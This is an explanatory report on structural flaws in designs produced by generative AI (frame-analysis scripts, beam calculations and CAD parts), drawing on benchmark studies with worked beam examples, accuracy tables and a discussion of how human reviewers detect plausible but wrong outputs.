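# Structural Errors in AI-Generated Designs and How Well Human Reviewers Catch Them

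## How a generated design reaches fabrication

Generative AI systems produce text, code, images or 3D shapes in response to a request, usually in ordinary language. Engineers and researchers have begun to use them for structural design, which means deciding how large, thick and firmly connected the pieces of an object must be for it to carry its loads. The objects range from building frames to small machined brackets. Software checks some of these designs, a person approves them, and then someone builds, prints or machines the result, including any errors that both the software and the person missed.

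Generated designs come in three forms. Language models write calculations, or scripts that set up an analysis model in engineering software. They also write programs that construct a CAD model, a computer description of a part's exact geometry used for analysis and manufacture. Image generators draw layouts, which are pictures that resemble floor plans, framing plans or workshop drawings.

### Loads, supports and bending

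A load is a force that a structure has to carry, such as its own weight, people and furniture, snow or wind. A support is a place where the structure rests on something else or fastens to it. The important property of a support is which movements it prevents. MechaniCalc's *Beam Analysis*, an online engineering reference, calls this the boundary condition, with the beam either fixed or free to move in each direction at each support. A simply supported beam lies on its two supports like a plank on trestles, so its ends stay up but can tilt. A beam with fixed ends is gripped so tightly at both ends that they cannot tilt. Real connections fall somewhere between the two, and the designer has to decide which assumption is closer.

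The load path is the continuous chain of material and connections that carries a load to the supports. It can change with the direction of the load. The US housing department's *Residential Structural Design Guide* notes that in a traditional timber-framed house, the roof and floors pass their weight down by resting on what lies below, so the connections contribute little. When a strong wind lifts the roof, those connections become critical, and hurricanes commonly tear off weakly attached roofs.

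When a load bends a beam, the bending moment at any point is the total turning effect of the forces on one side of that point. Each force's turning effect is the force multiplied by its distance from the point, measured in kilonewton-metres (kNm). Stress is force per unit area inside the material, and a beam fails in bending when the moment produces more stress than the material can take. Deflection is how far the beam moves under load. A beam can be strong enough to carry its load but still sag enough to crack the ceiling below it.

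Engineers can analyze a single beam with short formulas. For a whole frame or an oddly shaped bracket, they use finite element analysis (FEA), in which software divides the structure into small connected pieces and computes forces, stresses and movements from how the pieces act on one another. The software computes results for the model it is given, even if that model differs from the object someone intends to build.

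### From the request to the workshop

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models*, describe a system that turns a written description of a two-dimensional building frame into a script for one of three analysis programs, OpenSees, SAP2000 or ETABS. The user describes the frame under the headings geometry, supports, loads and materials. One language model extracts the numbers, and another plans the order of assembly, from the bottom up and from left to right. Others then work out the coordinates of every joint, link the joints with columns and beams, and attach the loads. The system collects the results in a single structured file, which a further group of models translates into the script. The whole process takes about two minutes.

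For SAP2000 and ETABS, an engineer then imports the script and checks the geometry, supports, loads and materials on screen before running the solver. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) also places a visual check at this point, while the engineer can still correct the model. The steps after the analysis are choosing member sizes, detailing the connections and producing the drawings. An authorized person approves this work before the fabricator starts cutting. In building work, that person is often a licensed engineer who is legally responsible for the result.

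CAD parts take a similar route. In *CADEngBench* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026), a test built for such parts, a model receives an engineering brief, reference views and a list of requirements, and writes a program that constructs the solid. Automated checks first confirm that the program runs and produces a valid solid, and that the solid can be exported to a standard exchange file and re-imported. They then check that the part has the dimensions and number of features in the brief, that its walls are at least 1.0 mm thick, and that its holes are at least 2.0 mm across and no deeper than eight times their diameter. Some parts then go through FEA alongside a reference part under the same loads. *CADEngBench* describes the wall and hole rules as general geometry screens, not as certification for manufacture. In practice a person would still have to approve the part before the file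 went to a printer or a milling machine.

A layout that exists only as an image skips most of this. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* (2026) observes that image models such as Nano Banana Pro can make pictures that look like blueprints but lack the dimensional precision needed for working from drawings. A picture also contains no joints, members or solid for a solver to analyse. Until someone redraws it as a model, a person can only check it by eye.

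Correcting an error costs more at each later stage because more work depends on it. While a beam is a line in a calculation, the engineer changes a number and reruns the calculation. Once drawings exist, the engineer also has to recheck the connections and neighbouring members. After fabrication, steel has to be scrapped, and after construction, a floor may need propping and people may have to move out. In *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004) used three costing methods to estimate the increase. They estimated that a requirements error costing 1 unit to fix while the team is still writing the requirements would cost 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and from 29 to more than 1,500 once the system is in operation. Those figures assume projects like a large spacecraft, a military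 aircraft or a small communications satellite. Costs should also rise at later stages for a building or a bracket, but there is no reason to expect the same multiples.

Some errors also become harder to see as construction proceeds. Max Mahdi Roozbahani, who teaches machine learning at Georgia Tech, argues in an opinion piece for the trade publication Construction Dive that the danger is greatest in work that later gets covered, such as foundations and reinforcing steel.

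### Plausible flaws, visible failures and hallucination

A structural flaw is an error in a design that would leave the built object too weak, too flexible, unstable, disconnected or unable to do its job. A misspelt label on a drawing is a structural flaw only if it leads someone to build the wrong thing.

Much faulty output never reaches a reviewer because a script stops with an error message or a CAD file does not open. These visible failures waste time but endanger no one. When Geng and colleagues asked GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, for SAP2000 files, it often headed a table "LOAD PATTERNS" where the program requires "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS". SAP2000 matches such names exactly, so the import failed immediately.

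A plausible flaw is a structural flaw hidden in output that runs, opens or looks complete. Geng and colleagues show one in a script that GPT-5.2 wrote for OpenSees. The frame had three bays, the middle one lower than its neighbours. The script ran a beam from the leftmost column to the rightmost, even though the middle bay lacked that storey. *Foundation Models for Automatic CAD Generation* (2026) warns of a comparable problem in CAD, where a script that parses without error can still produce wrong dimensions or missing features. Singh and colleagues also describe flaws that a picture of the part would not show, such as a named dimension that controls the wrong feature.

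People often call all such errors hallucinations, but a hallucination is content that a generative model presents as correct although neither the request nor the facts support it. Some hallucinations fail visibly. Llama-3.3 70B, the model tested in *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis* (2025), specified types of structural element that do not exist in the software. Others go unnoticed. In the failed runs of the three-dimensional frame study, the model that assigned loads sometimes added loads that were not in the request. At other times it left out loads that were in the request. These errors are omissions rather than hallucinations, and they are often more dangerous because a missing load tends to make members too small.

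A design can also be wrong without containing any invented facts. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis*, gave Llama-3.3 simple beam problems and published some of its wrong answers. In one problem, the load sat on top of one support. The model correctly wrote that the two support forces must add up to the load, but it left out the equation for turning effects and assumed that the supports shared the load equally. For a 10 kN load, that gives 5 kN at each support, when the support under the load actually carries all 10 kN. In another answer, the model used the right principles but made an algebra mistake. A reviewer who looked only for invented facts would have no reason to flag either answer.

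### A beam with two thirds of the required strength

Take a simply supported beam that spans 6 m and carries 20 kN on every metre, roughly the weight of two tonnes per metre. The total load is 120 kN, so each support pushes up with 60 kN. The largest bending moment is at the middle of the span. Seen from there, the support force of 60 kN acts 3 m away and contributes 180 kNm, while the 60 kN of load on that half of the beam acts on average 1.5 m away and takes off 90 kNm. The difference is 90 kNm. The standard formula, with w for the load per metre and L for the span, gives the same result:

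M = wL²/8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kNm

Now suppose that a generated calculation uses the formula for a beam with fixed ends. According to MechaniCalc's *Beam Deflection Tables*, the moment in that case is wL²/12 at the ends and wL²/24 in the middle. The calculation takes the larger value:

M = wL²/12 = 20 × 6² / 12 = 60 kNm

The arithmetic is correct, the units agree and the formula is real, but it applies to a different beam. This mistake is easy to make because reference tables print the cases together. The American Wood Council's *Beam Design Formulas with Shear and Moment Diagrams* (2007) lists 32 cases, including both of these beams under the same uniform load.

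The bending stress in a beam is the moment divided by the section modulus, a measure of how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Suppose the steel can withstand 240 N/mm² and the designer applies a safety factor of 1.5, which gives an allowable stress of 160 N/mm². The beam needs a section modulus of 562,500 mm³ to carry the true moment within that limit, but the generated calculation gives only 375,000 mm³, two thirds as much. Under the full design load, the stress in the smaller beam reaches 240 N/mm², which leaves no safety margin.

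According to HUD, most safety factors in residential design lie between 1.5 and 2.5, and they cover uncertainties such as weak material and unusually heavy loads. At a factor of 2.5, the flawed beam would still have a margin of about 1.7. It might well stand for years at either end of that range. HUD puts the average sustained load of people and furniture in a house at only 15 to 20 percent of the value designers use, so ordinary use may never load the beam enough to reveal the flaw.

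The deflection check misses the undersized beam because it uses the formula for fixed ends, which gives one fifth of the true deflection. The deflection in the middle of a simply supported beam is 5wL⁴/384EI, where E is the stiffness of the material and I measures the stiffness of the cross-section's shape. Fixing the ends adds a moment of wL²/12 at each end, which reduces the deflection by 4wL⁴/384EI and leaves wL⁴/384EI. If the smaller beam is 240 mm deep, with I equal to 45 million mm⁴ and E to 200,000 N/mm², it sags 37.5 mm, but the generated calculation gives 7.5 mm. With a limit of one four-hundredth of the span, or 15 mm, the beam appears to sag half the allowed amount when it actually sags two and a half times the limit.

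So the second check repeats the first check's mistake and seems to confirm its result. FEA would also miss the mistake if the script fixed the ends of the beam, because the solver would correctly calculate 60 kNm for the wrong model. To find the mistake, a reviewer has to compare the assumed supports with the connections on the drawings, or calculate the moment independently using the right support condition.

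### Measuring flaws and reviews

The flaw rate, the share of generated designs that contain a structural flaw, depends heavily on which designs are counted. In the OpenSees trials of Geng and colleagues, 51% of GPT-5.2's scripts ran and 18% gave the right internal forces. About a third of all the scripts therefore ran but gave wrong forces. Among the scripts that ran, and so could have reached a reviewer, nearly two thirds were wrong. Both figures are only proxies for a flaw rate, because a wrong force diagram can also err on the safe side.

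A reviewer's performance is measured by detection, false acceptance and false rejection rates. Suppose an engineer receives 200 generated designs, of which 40 contain a structural flaw, a flaw rate of 20%. She identifies the flaw in 30 of the 40 and approves the other 10, so her detection rate is 75% and her false acceptance rate, the share of flawed designs she approves, is 25%. Multiplying the false acceptance rate by the flaw rate shows that 5% of all the designs are flawed and still go to fabrication. She also rejects 16 of the 160 correct designs, a false rejection rate of 10%. False rejections waste work and, after enough of them, make people less willing to heed the next warning. The detection rate is not enough to judge a reviewer, because someone who rejected every design would detect every flaw but be of no use.

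Some studies count individual errors instead of whole designs. Researchers deliberately put mistakes, called seeded errors, in a drawing or calculation and record how many each reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds eight out of ten has a detection rate of 80%, but the design is still unsafe if one of the two missed errors is in the support condition of the main beam.

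## Errors in generated calculations and analysis models

To set up a structural analysis, a language model has to turn a paragraph of text into a long list of exact commands, and a mistake in any of them can change the forces the solver calculates. Most measurements of these mistakes come from one research group at the University of Miami. For *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*, the group assembled 20 plane frames (flat frames of columns and beams, like a slice through a building), and it reused them in two later studies.

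Each frame's name gives the number of storeys in each bay, the space between two neighbouring lines of columns. A 3-2-4 frame has three storeys in the left bay, two in the middle and four in the right. Every bay is 6 m wide and every column base is fixed. Each beam carries 10 kN per metre, and a sideways force of 50 kN pushes on the left side at each storey.

### Where errors enter the script

The script first defines the nodes, the points where members meet or rest on the ground. The 3-2-4 frame has 18 nodes, and the language model must calculate each position by adding bay widths and storey heights. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Llama-3.3 had the right storey heights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m but put the top three floors at 13, 16 and 18 m instead of 12, 14 and 15 m. A frame modelled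 3 m too tall usually overstates the effect of sideways forces, so this error would tend to make the structure heavier than necessary.

Duplicate nodes, which share a location but have different numbers, are more dangerous. If a beam ends at one and a column at the other, the solver treats the two members as unconnected even though they touch on screen. In an extreme case, Llama-3.3 built each bay as a separate frame that shared no nodes or members with its neighbours. The researchers saw this only after they had repaired the syntax of its scripts by hand. In such a model, the left-hand bay resists all of the sideways force, and the other bays seem to need no resistance to it.

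The 3-2-4 frame needs 14 columns and 9 beams, and each must join the right pair of nodes. Geng and colleagues published three of GPT-5.2's faulty scripts for this frame. One left out nodes, so the members that should have met there were incomplete. Another joined support nodes to each other. The third, described earlier, had one long beam across all three bays.

Suppose this long beam connects only to the outer columns and carries the usual 10 kN per metre. It is 18 m long, so its total load is 180 kN, and each outer column takes 90 kN. The real third storey has two 6 m beams that carry 60 kN each, so each of the four column lines takes roughly 30 kN. An engineer who sized the columns from the wrong model would make the outer ones too heavy and the inner ones too light.

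*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* reports that failed runs sometimes gave columns the cross-section meant for beams. In the paper's example, the beam section has less than half the bending stiffness of the column section. A column with the wrong section is therefore too flexible in the model, and the solver assigns too much of the bending to neighbouring members.

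An error in the supports changes where the load goes. Liu and colleagues found that their system for analysing single beams occasionally added a roller that did not exist, a support that holds a beam up but lets it slide, at the free end of an overhanging beam. Their beams are 10 m long, with one support at the left end and one in the middle. If a 10 kN load hangs from the free end and there is no roller there, balancing the turning effects about the left end shows that the middle support pushes up with 10 × 10 / 5 = 20 kN. The left support then holds the beam down with 10 kN, and the bending moment over the middle support is 10 × 5 = 50 kNm.

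With an invented roller directly under the load, the solver calculates 10 kN at the roller and zero everywhere else. A designer who relied on that result would neither size the beam for 50 kNm nor fasten down its left end.

The script then applies the loads. In the 3-2-4 frame, the three sideways forces add up to 150 kN and the nine loaded beams carry 540 kN in total. In one of the runs that Geng and colleagues examined for their March 2026 study, the model handling the loads skipped a beam, omitting 60 kN. Liu and colleagues' system spread a load meant for the stretch from 1 m to 2 m over 0 to 2 m, which doubled the total load. Both scripts can run, but only the missing load makes the structure too weak.

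The last commands set how the solver applies the loads and solves the model. Even for constant loads, OpenSees needs a load pattern and a time series, which defines how the loads vary with time. GPT-4o left these out of some scripts, which then stopped with an error. Mistakes at this stage therefore often cause visible failures, while mistakes in geometry, supports and loads are more likely to go unnoticed.

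### Scripts that run and scripts that are right

Geng and colleagues compared OpenSees, SAP2000 and ETABS by giving GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each of the 20 frames ten times per program. They counted a script as correct only if its internal force diagrams matched a reference solution. In the 2025 study, three older models had the same number of trials with OpenSeesPy, the Python version of OpenSees. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the two studies, with 200 OpenSees trials for each model.

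| Model | Scripts that ran | Correct scripts | Ran but wrong | Wrong share of those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 177 | 74 | 103 | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 102 | 36 | 66 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 158 | 158 | 0 | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is much more accurate than GPT-4o, but it produced 103 wrong analysis models that looked finished. GPT-4o would have misled nobody, because none of its scripts ran. Writing valid commands and placing the members correctly are separate abilities. If a language model improves only at writing commands, scripts that would have visibly failed will run and produce analysis models that look plausible but are wrong.

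Gemini 3 Pro failed in 42 of its 200 trials, but every failure was visible. A reviewer is therefore much better placed with Gemini 3 Pro than with GPT-5.2, and the difference is larger than their accuracies of 79% and 18% suggest. Gemini 3 Pro may still produce plausible flaws. Even if its 158 successful runs were independent, they would be compatible with a true rate of such flaws of up to about 2%, and repeated runs on the same 20 frames are not independent.

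Accuracy also varied widely between frames, which the averages don't show. GPT-5.2 was right in six of ten runs on its best frame and in none on most of the others. An engineer who got a good answer on one building would therefore know little about how well the model would do on the next.

Matching force diagrams is a strict test of the forces, but it can miss errors in deflection. In a linear model under ordinary loads, the internal forces depend on the members' relative stiffness. A script that gives all of the steel half its real stiffness would therefore double every deflection without changing the force diagrams, and it would count as correct.

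GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 0% with SAP2000 and ETABS because the programs could not import the files they generated. SAP2000 requires one table for the nodes each member joins and another for its cross-section, but GPT-5.2 often merged the two. Gemini 3 Pro got the table headings right but invented column names, such as "GlobalX" where the program requires "XorR". ETABS organizes a building by storeys, but both models listed every node and member by its coordinates.

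### Beam problems in words and in code

A wrong written answer usually looks plausible because, unlike a script, it cannot crash. Liu and colleagues asked Llama-3.3 70B for the support forces of 10 m beams. They moved the load along the beam in steps of 1 m and repeated each question 500 times. For beams with a support at each end, the model was right in 87.1% of runs with a point load and 93.6% with a short distributed load. Average accuracy fell when they combined a point load with a distributed load, to 75.8% if the distributed load was full-length and 73.1% if it was short.

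Accuracy on the overhanging beams dropped much further once the load moved past the middle support. With a point load on the overhang and a distributed load along the full length, the model was right in fewer than 10% of runs at some positions.

Accuracy also dipped when a load sat directly over a support, as in the wrong answer described earlier. This is one of the easiest cases to calculate by hand, so a reviewer who checks only the steps people find hard could miss the error. In another published answer, the model got the size of a support force right but gave its direction as down instead of up. A contractor needs to know the direction because a beam that pulls away from its support needs an anchor, while a beam that presses on it needs a bearing.

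Liu and colleagues then had the same model write OpenSeesPy code, so that the solver did the arithmetic. Their prompt contained a complete worked example, instructions for the main commands, a sequence of reasoning steps and blocks of code the model was not allowed to change. The system was right in more than 99% of runs on the original beams. On three new problems, its accuracy was 100%, 99.8% and 99.6%.

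They also tested the prompt with parts removed. Without the complete example, accuracy on the three new problems fell to zero because the generated code was incomplete or in the wrong order and stopped running. Without the instructions for the main commands, accuracy was 2.6%, 29.6% and 62.3%, and most of the errors were misplaced nodes and misapplied loads. Code with errors like these can still run. The full system made few mistakes, but they included the invented roller and the stretched load, which a reviewer would have trouble seeing.

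### Dividing the work among agents

Frames need many more commands than beams, and a good prompt for a single language model was not enough to get them right. The Miami group divided the work among agents, each a language model that does one narrow task and passes its result to the next.

In the 2025 system, one agent lists the nodes and members by following rules that engineers wrote. The lowest storey of the first bay needs four nodes and three members, and each further storey in that bay adds two nodes and three members. The lowest storey of a later bay adds two nodes and two members, because it shares a column with the bay to its left. For each higher storey of a later bay, the agent has to check whether the bay to the left reaches the same height. If it does, the new storey adds one node and two members. Otherwise, it adds two nodes and three members.

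In the 3-2-4 frame, the third and fourth storeys of the right-hand bay rise above the middle bay, so each needs an extra node and an extra length of column on its left side. An agent that doesn't compare the heights of the two bays leaves these out. With the rules, the system was right in every run on three-bay frames and in 88% of runs on five-bay frames. Its lowest accuracy was 60%, on the 2-3-1-4-5 frame.

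The researchers then gave a single agent the same rules and a complete code template, and asked it to work out the geometry and write the code in one step. They ran it ten times on each of three frames. Its code ran, but all 30 results were wrong, typically because a node was missing where a storey rose above its neighbour. The divided system got all 30 right. Both versions used Llama-3.3, which had failed visibly in all 200 of its trials without help. The template prevented the crashes but not the geometry errors, so every result from the single agent was a plausible flaw.

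In the March 2026 study, Geng and colleagues added checkpoints written in ordinary code. One checks that the plan has as many bays and storeys as the description. Another checks for duplicate nodes, duplicate members, members with an end that matches no node, and unused nodes. If a check fails, the agents try again, up to five times. They also used two different language models, GPT-OSS 120B for planning and geometry and Llama-3.3 for loads and code. The system reached 99% accuracy over the 20 frames. With one model in every role, accuracy fell to 90% for GPT-OSS, 79% for Llama-3.3 and 69% for Qwen-3 235B.

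In April 2026, Geng and colleagues published a version that writes for three programs. It was right in 98% of runs for OpenSees, 100% for SAP2000 and 99% for ETABS. The comparison with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro overstates the benefit of dividing the work alone, because the agents received each program's syntax rules while the general-purpose models received only the problem and the required file format. Much of the difference on SAP2000 and ETABS may therefore come from those rules.

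Geng and colleagues suggest that engineers compare the results from the three programs as a further check. This can reveal a faulty translation into one program's commands, but not a mistake in the shared file from which the agents write all three scripts, because all three programs would then calculate the same wrong forces.

These systems work only on rectangular frames with vertical columns and horizontal beams. They cannot handle diagonal bracing or cantilevers, and the tests cover only static loads on elastic material. The description normally follows a fixed template. In the March study, however, three architecture students each described a frame in their own way, and the system was right in all ten runs on each. The same group built the frames, agents and tests and reused the 20 frames while improving the system, so accuracy on an unfamiliar project could be lower.

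The descriptions also give the loads, the member sizes and the base supports (all fixed), which an engineer would normally have to determine. The mistake in the earlier beam example, a support condition that did not match the real connection, can hardly arise when the request already contains the right one. An accuracy of 99% therefore shows that the system nearly always built the model described, but not that the description suited the building.

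### Three-dimensional frames

A three-dimensional model has many more parts, and a complete SAP2000 script for one can exceed a thousand lines. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* covers ten irregular buildings of up to seven storeys, including L-shaped plans and buildings with an open atrium. The researchers built a reference model of each by hand, ran each problem ten times, and accepted a script only if every monitored response was within 1% of the reference.

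Their agents were right in 90% of runs, and in at least 80% on every building. Without agents, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were never right. SAP2000 imported 4% of GPT-5.4's scripts and 47% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Many of the imported scripts then stopped on further syntax errors, so plausible flaws can explain at most 47% of Gemini's failures, and probably fewer.

The geometry was also often wrong. When asked for an atrium three bays wide, GPT-5.4 left out the floor across all five bays of the middle row in one run, and in another it put floor panels in some bays but not others. The floor load in these problems is 10 kN per square metre, so each missing 5 m by 6 m panel removes 300 kN of load from the model, and the beams and columns below it are sized too small. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out many beams in two of its published runs.

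The study also used three of the buildings to measure how much each division of work among agents contributed to accuracy. Removing the agent that converts the building into a separate plan for each floor reduced accuracy from 80–90% to 20–50%. When a single agent placed the nodes, beams and floor panels, accuracy was 50–70%. When a single agent wrote the whole script from the finished geometry, accuracy was zero, mainly because of wrong sections, missing loads and references that did not match the geometry.

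In the full system, the remaining errors were wrong or missing sections and the missing or extra loads described earlier. The system assigns sections and loads after its last geometry checkpoint. The checkpoints in the plane-frame system cover the plan and the geometry but not the loads. A reviewer of such a model should therefore spend less time counting nodes and more time comparing the loads and sections with the request.

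GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the newest general-purpose models in these frame tests, but such results become outdated quickly. On the plane frames, accuracy rose from 37% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the October 2025 study to 79% for Gemini 3 Pro in a study six months later. The later study also used a different prompt and script format, so the newer model may not account for the whole increase.

### Broader tests of engineering ability

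Frame studies test whether a model can analyse a structure that someone else has designed. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues test whether models can produce designs themselves, using EngDesign, a set of 101 tasks from nine branches of engineering. Engineers wrote a simulation or another executable test for each task, so a design can pass without resembling a reference answer. On the 13 structural tasks, the pass rate ranged from 23% for OpenAI's o1 to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best result across all nine branches was 34%, for OpenAI's o3.

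A design passes EngDesign only if it meets every requirement, so a failure is not necessarily a structural flaw. For example, a bracket that is strong enough can fail because it is too heavy. The structural results also rest on only 13 tasks with three trials each, so a single task can move a model's pass rate by almost eight percentage points.

Guo and colleagues classified the failures of three models across all nine branches. Missing engineering knowledge accounted for 31% to 33% of the error labels, broken constraints for 25% to 36%, and memorized solutions that did not fit the task for 11% to 19%. Hallucination accounted for 12% to 13%, and calculation errors for 6% to 9%. A reviewer who only looked for invented facts and checked the arithmetic would address less than a quarter of the errors.

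*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests the professional knowledge of nine models, rather than finished designs, using 4,800 questions in Chinese on architecture, engineering and construction. Most questions offer four possible answers, so a model that guessed would get about a quarter of those right. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, grades only the long documents, such as design proposals, using criteria that experts wrote. The researchers chose it because its scores agreed best with those of human experts.

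In AECBench, a model gave the correct seismic grade for a building, which determines how strict its earthquake design must be, when asked only for that grade. It consistently got the grade wrong when writing a full design proposal. An engineer who tests a model's knowledge of the rules with separate questions may therefore be wrongly reassured about a document that breaks them. Models also did poorly on questions that depended on tables in building codes.

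In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write 57,750 questions with reference answers in nine fields of engineering. They tested seven language models on about a tenth of the questions, and three others scored each answer from 1 to 5 against the reference. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 4.48, and scored 2 or lower on 0.1% of questions. Every model scored lowest on design questions.

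An average score of 4.48 out of 5 does not show what share of the answers contained flaws. If a reference answer used the formula for the wrong kind of beam, the scoring could penalize a correct answer and reward one that repeated the mistake. Naser and colleagues put the risk of hallucination at no more than 1.7%, partly because leading models from different companies agreed. That agreement is weaker evidence if the models learned the same mistake from similar texts.

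The error rates from these tests cannot be pooled because they measure different things. The plane-frame studies count scripts that fail to produce the correct forces, including scripts that never ran. The beam study counts wrong support forces. EngDesign counts designs that miss any requirement, AECBench mostly counts wrong choices among four answers, and ERI averages marks. The tests also use different prompts and models.

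Llama-3.3 70B's results varied widely with the task and setup. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 on ERI and was right in 73% to 94% of runs on beams with a support at each end, depending on the loads. On the plane frames, none of its 200 unaided scripts ran. When it wrote the code from geometry prepared by another model, 99% of the results were right.

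## Errors in generated CAD parts and assemblies

A language model usually produces a CAD part by writing a program, as it does for a building frame, but the result is a shape rather than a set of forces. The frame studies could compare every script with a reference force diagram, whereas a bracket or gripper can take many acceptable shapes, so researchers test it in stages. They check that the part forms a proper solid and has the requested dimensions and features. Some also analyse it under load or test how it connects to neighbouring parts. Designs that pass one test often fail the next.

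### From program to solid

Singh and colleagues have models write programs in CadQuery, a Python library for CAD. A program for a mounting plate might draw a rectangle, stretch it into a block of the right thickness, and subtract a cylinder for each bolt hole. Each program has to list its adjustable dimensions at the top and build the part in one function, so that the benchmark can change a dimension and rebuild the part.

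A geometry kernel, the software that does the geometric calculations, carries out these commands and computes the part's faces and edges. CAD systems store the part as a list of the faces that enclose the material and the edges where they meet. The solid is valid if its faces close without gaps, do not cut through one another, and meet in pairs along their edges. Software cannot reliably tell the inside of an invalid solid from the outside, and analysis or machining programs may reject it.

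The kernel carries out commands even when they are wrong, and the flawed result can look plausible. If the program places a hole's cylinder beside the plate, the subtraction removes nothing and the program finishes normally. If the cylinder is too short, a through-hole stops partway. If a stiffening rib ends 0.1 mm short of the plate, the result is two separate valid solids.

### What a rendering leaves out

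A rendering shows only the outer surfaces of a part from one direction. A closed box with 1 mm walls looks the same as one with 2 mm walls, but the thinner box's flat panels have an eighth of the bending stiffness and a quarter of the bending strength, because stiffness rises with the cube of thickness and strength with its square. Internal passages are also hidden, and a 0.1 mm gap between two parts is usually too narrow to see.

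A picture without dimensions also gives no indication of size. *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models* (Zou, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by giving it seven rendered views of each of six objects and asking for CAD models. For a small sensor housing, the outlines of the generated model and the original overlapped by 99%, but the generated housing was 107 mm long and the original was 27 mm. The images contained no scale, so the correct size was impossible to determine.

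The sensor's housing was four times too large, which anyone holding the sensor would notice. Smaller errors are easier to miss. The outline of a generated car suspension arm overlapped the correct outline by 95%, but its longest side was 395 mm instead of 489 mm. If every dimension shrinks to 81%, the cross-sections shrink to 65% of their area, and the same forces cause about 1.5 times the stress. The arm also lacked the rounded transitions at its roots, which normally reduce the stress where sections meet.

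### Valid solids that miss their requirements

CADEngBench, published by Singh and colleagues in August 2026, contains 300 parts, with 159 taken from a collection of CadQuery programs and 141 from designs made in Autodesk's Fusion 360. Eight models each made one attempt at every part, for a total of 2,400 programs. Of these, 1,030 produced a valid solid, but 598 of the valid solids (58.1%) broke at least one of the engineering and manufacturing requirements that the benchmark could check.

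The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, with 300 attempts for each model.

| Model | Valid solids | Met all requirements | Valid but failed | Share of valid solids that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 174 | 85 | 89 | 51% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 160 | 73 | 87 | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 158 | 90 | 68 | 43% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 144 | 38 | 106 | 74% |
| GLM-4.6V | 142 | 40 | 102 | 72% |
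| GPT-5.2 | 124 | 66 | 58 | 47% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 88 | 25 | 63 | 72% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 40 | 15 | 25 | 63% |

Llama 4 Maverick produced more valid solids than GPT-5.2, but it also produced almost twice as many that looked finished yet failed a requirement. The frame tests showed the same pattern.

The requirements behind the 58.1% figure cover the wall and hole limits described earlier, the number of solids, the overall dimensions, and the number, diameter, depth and position of round holes. The figure is not a flaw rate, because a cover that is slightly too long fails just as a bracket without a bolt hole does, although only the bracket might come loose. A part can meet every requirement and still be too weak, because the checks apply no load. They also do not test whether a cutting tool can reach every surface or whether the tolerances are achievable.

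The test used eight older models, including the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 and the September 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. All eight ran with step-by-step reasoning off or at its lowest setting, and none could use error messages to try again. A current model that can run and revise its code should do considerably better.

### Comparing stress with a reference part

For 164 of the parts, Singh and colleagues used finite element analysis (FEA) to compare the generated part with the original. In the simulations, they pulled 89 parts lengthwise, fixed 31 at one end and pushed the other end sideways, and applied an acceleration to the other 44. Both parts in each pair had the same load, supports and material, which was about as stiff as aluminium. The material yields at 250 MPa, so a safety factor of 2 gives an allowable stress of 125 MPa.

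For parts with a force on one surface, the stress and the largest movement must be between 0.8 and 1.25 times the values for the original. The benchmark expresses this limit with a logarithm:

|ln(generated / original)| ≤ ln 1.25 ≈ 0.223

On a logarithmic scale, a stress 1.25 times too high and one 1.25 times too low count as equally large errors. For accelerated parts, the stress may differ by a factor of up to 1.5. A part also fails if its stress exceeds 125 MPa or if it moves by more than 2% of its characteristic length.

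Among cases with a comparable original, the pass rate ranged from 27% for GLM-4.6V to 46% for Gemini 3 Flash. Across all eight models, 593 of 1,726 such cases passed. In 573 cases, the analysis never started because the software could not divide the part into elements or apply the loads and supports. In another 554, the analysis finished but the results were outside the limits. The solver itself failed only five times, and only about half of the completed analyses passed, so a completed run is weak evidence that the part is right.

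The differences between models are uncertain. No two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons. The 1,726 cases also come from far fewer designs, because the benchmark analyses some parts at several sizes.

One published failure is a flange, a flat rim with bolt holes around a cone. The program was supposed to let an engineer change the radius of the rim alone, but the base of the cone and the circle of bolt holes changed with it. At the smallest radius, the stress was 3.43 MPa in the generated flange and 1.15 MPa in the original:

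3.43 / 1.15 ≈ 2.98, and ln 2.98 ≈ 1.09

This is far outside the tolerance, but the generated flange is in no danger of breaking under the test load, because its stress is less than 3% of the allowable 125 MPa. Stress in this kind of analysis is proportional to load, so the generated flange would reach the limit at about 36 times the test load. At 40 times the test load, its stress would be 137 MPa, compared with 46 MPa for the original.

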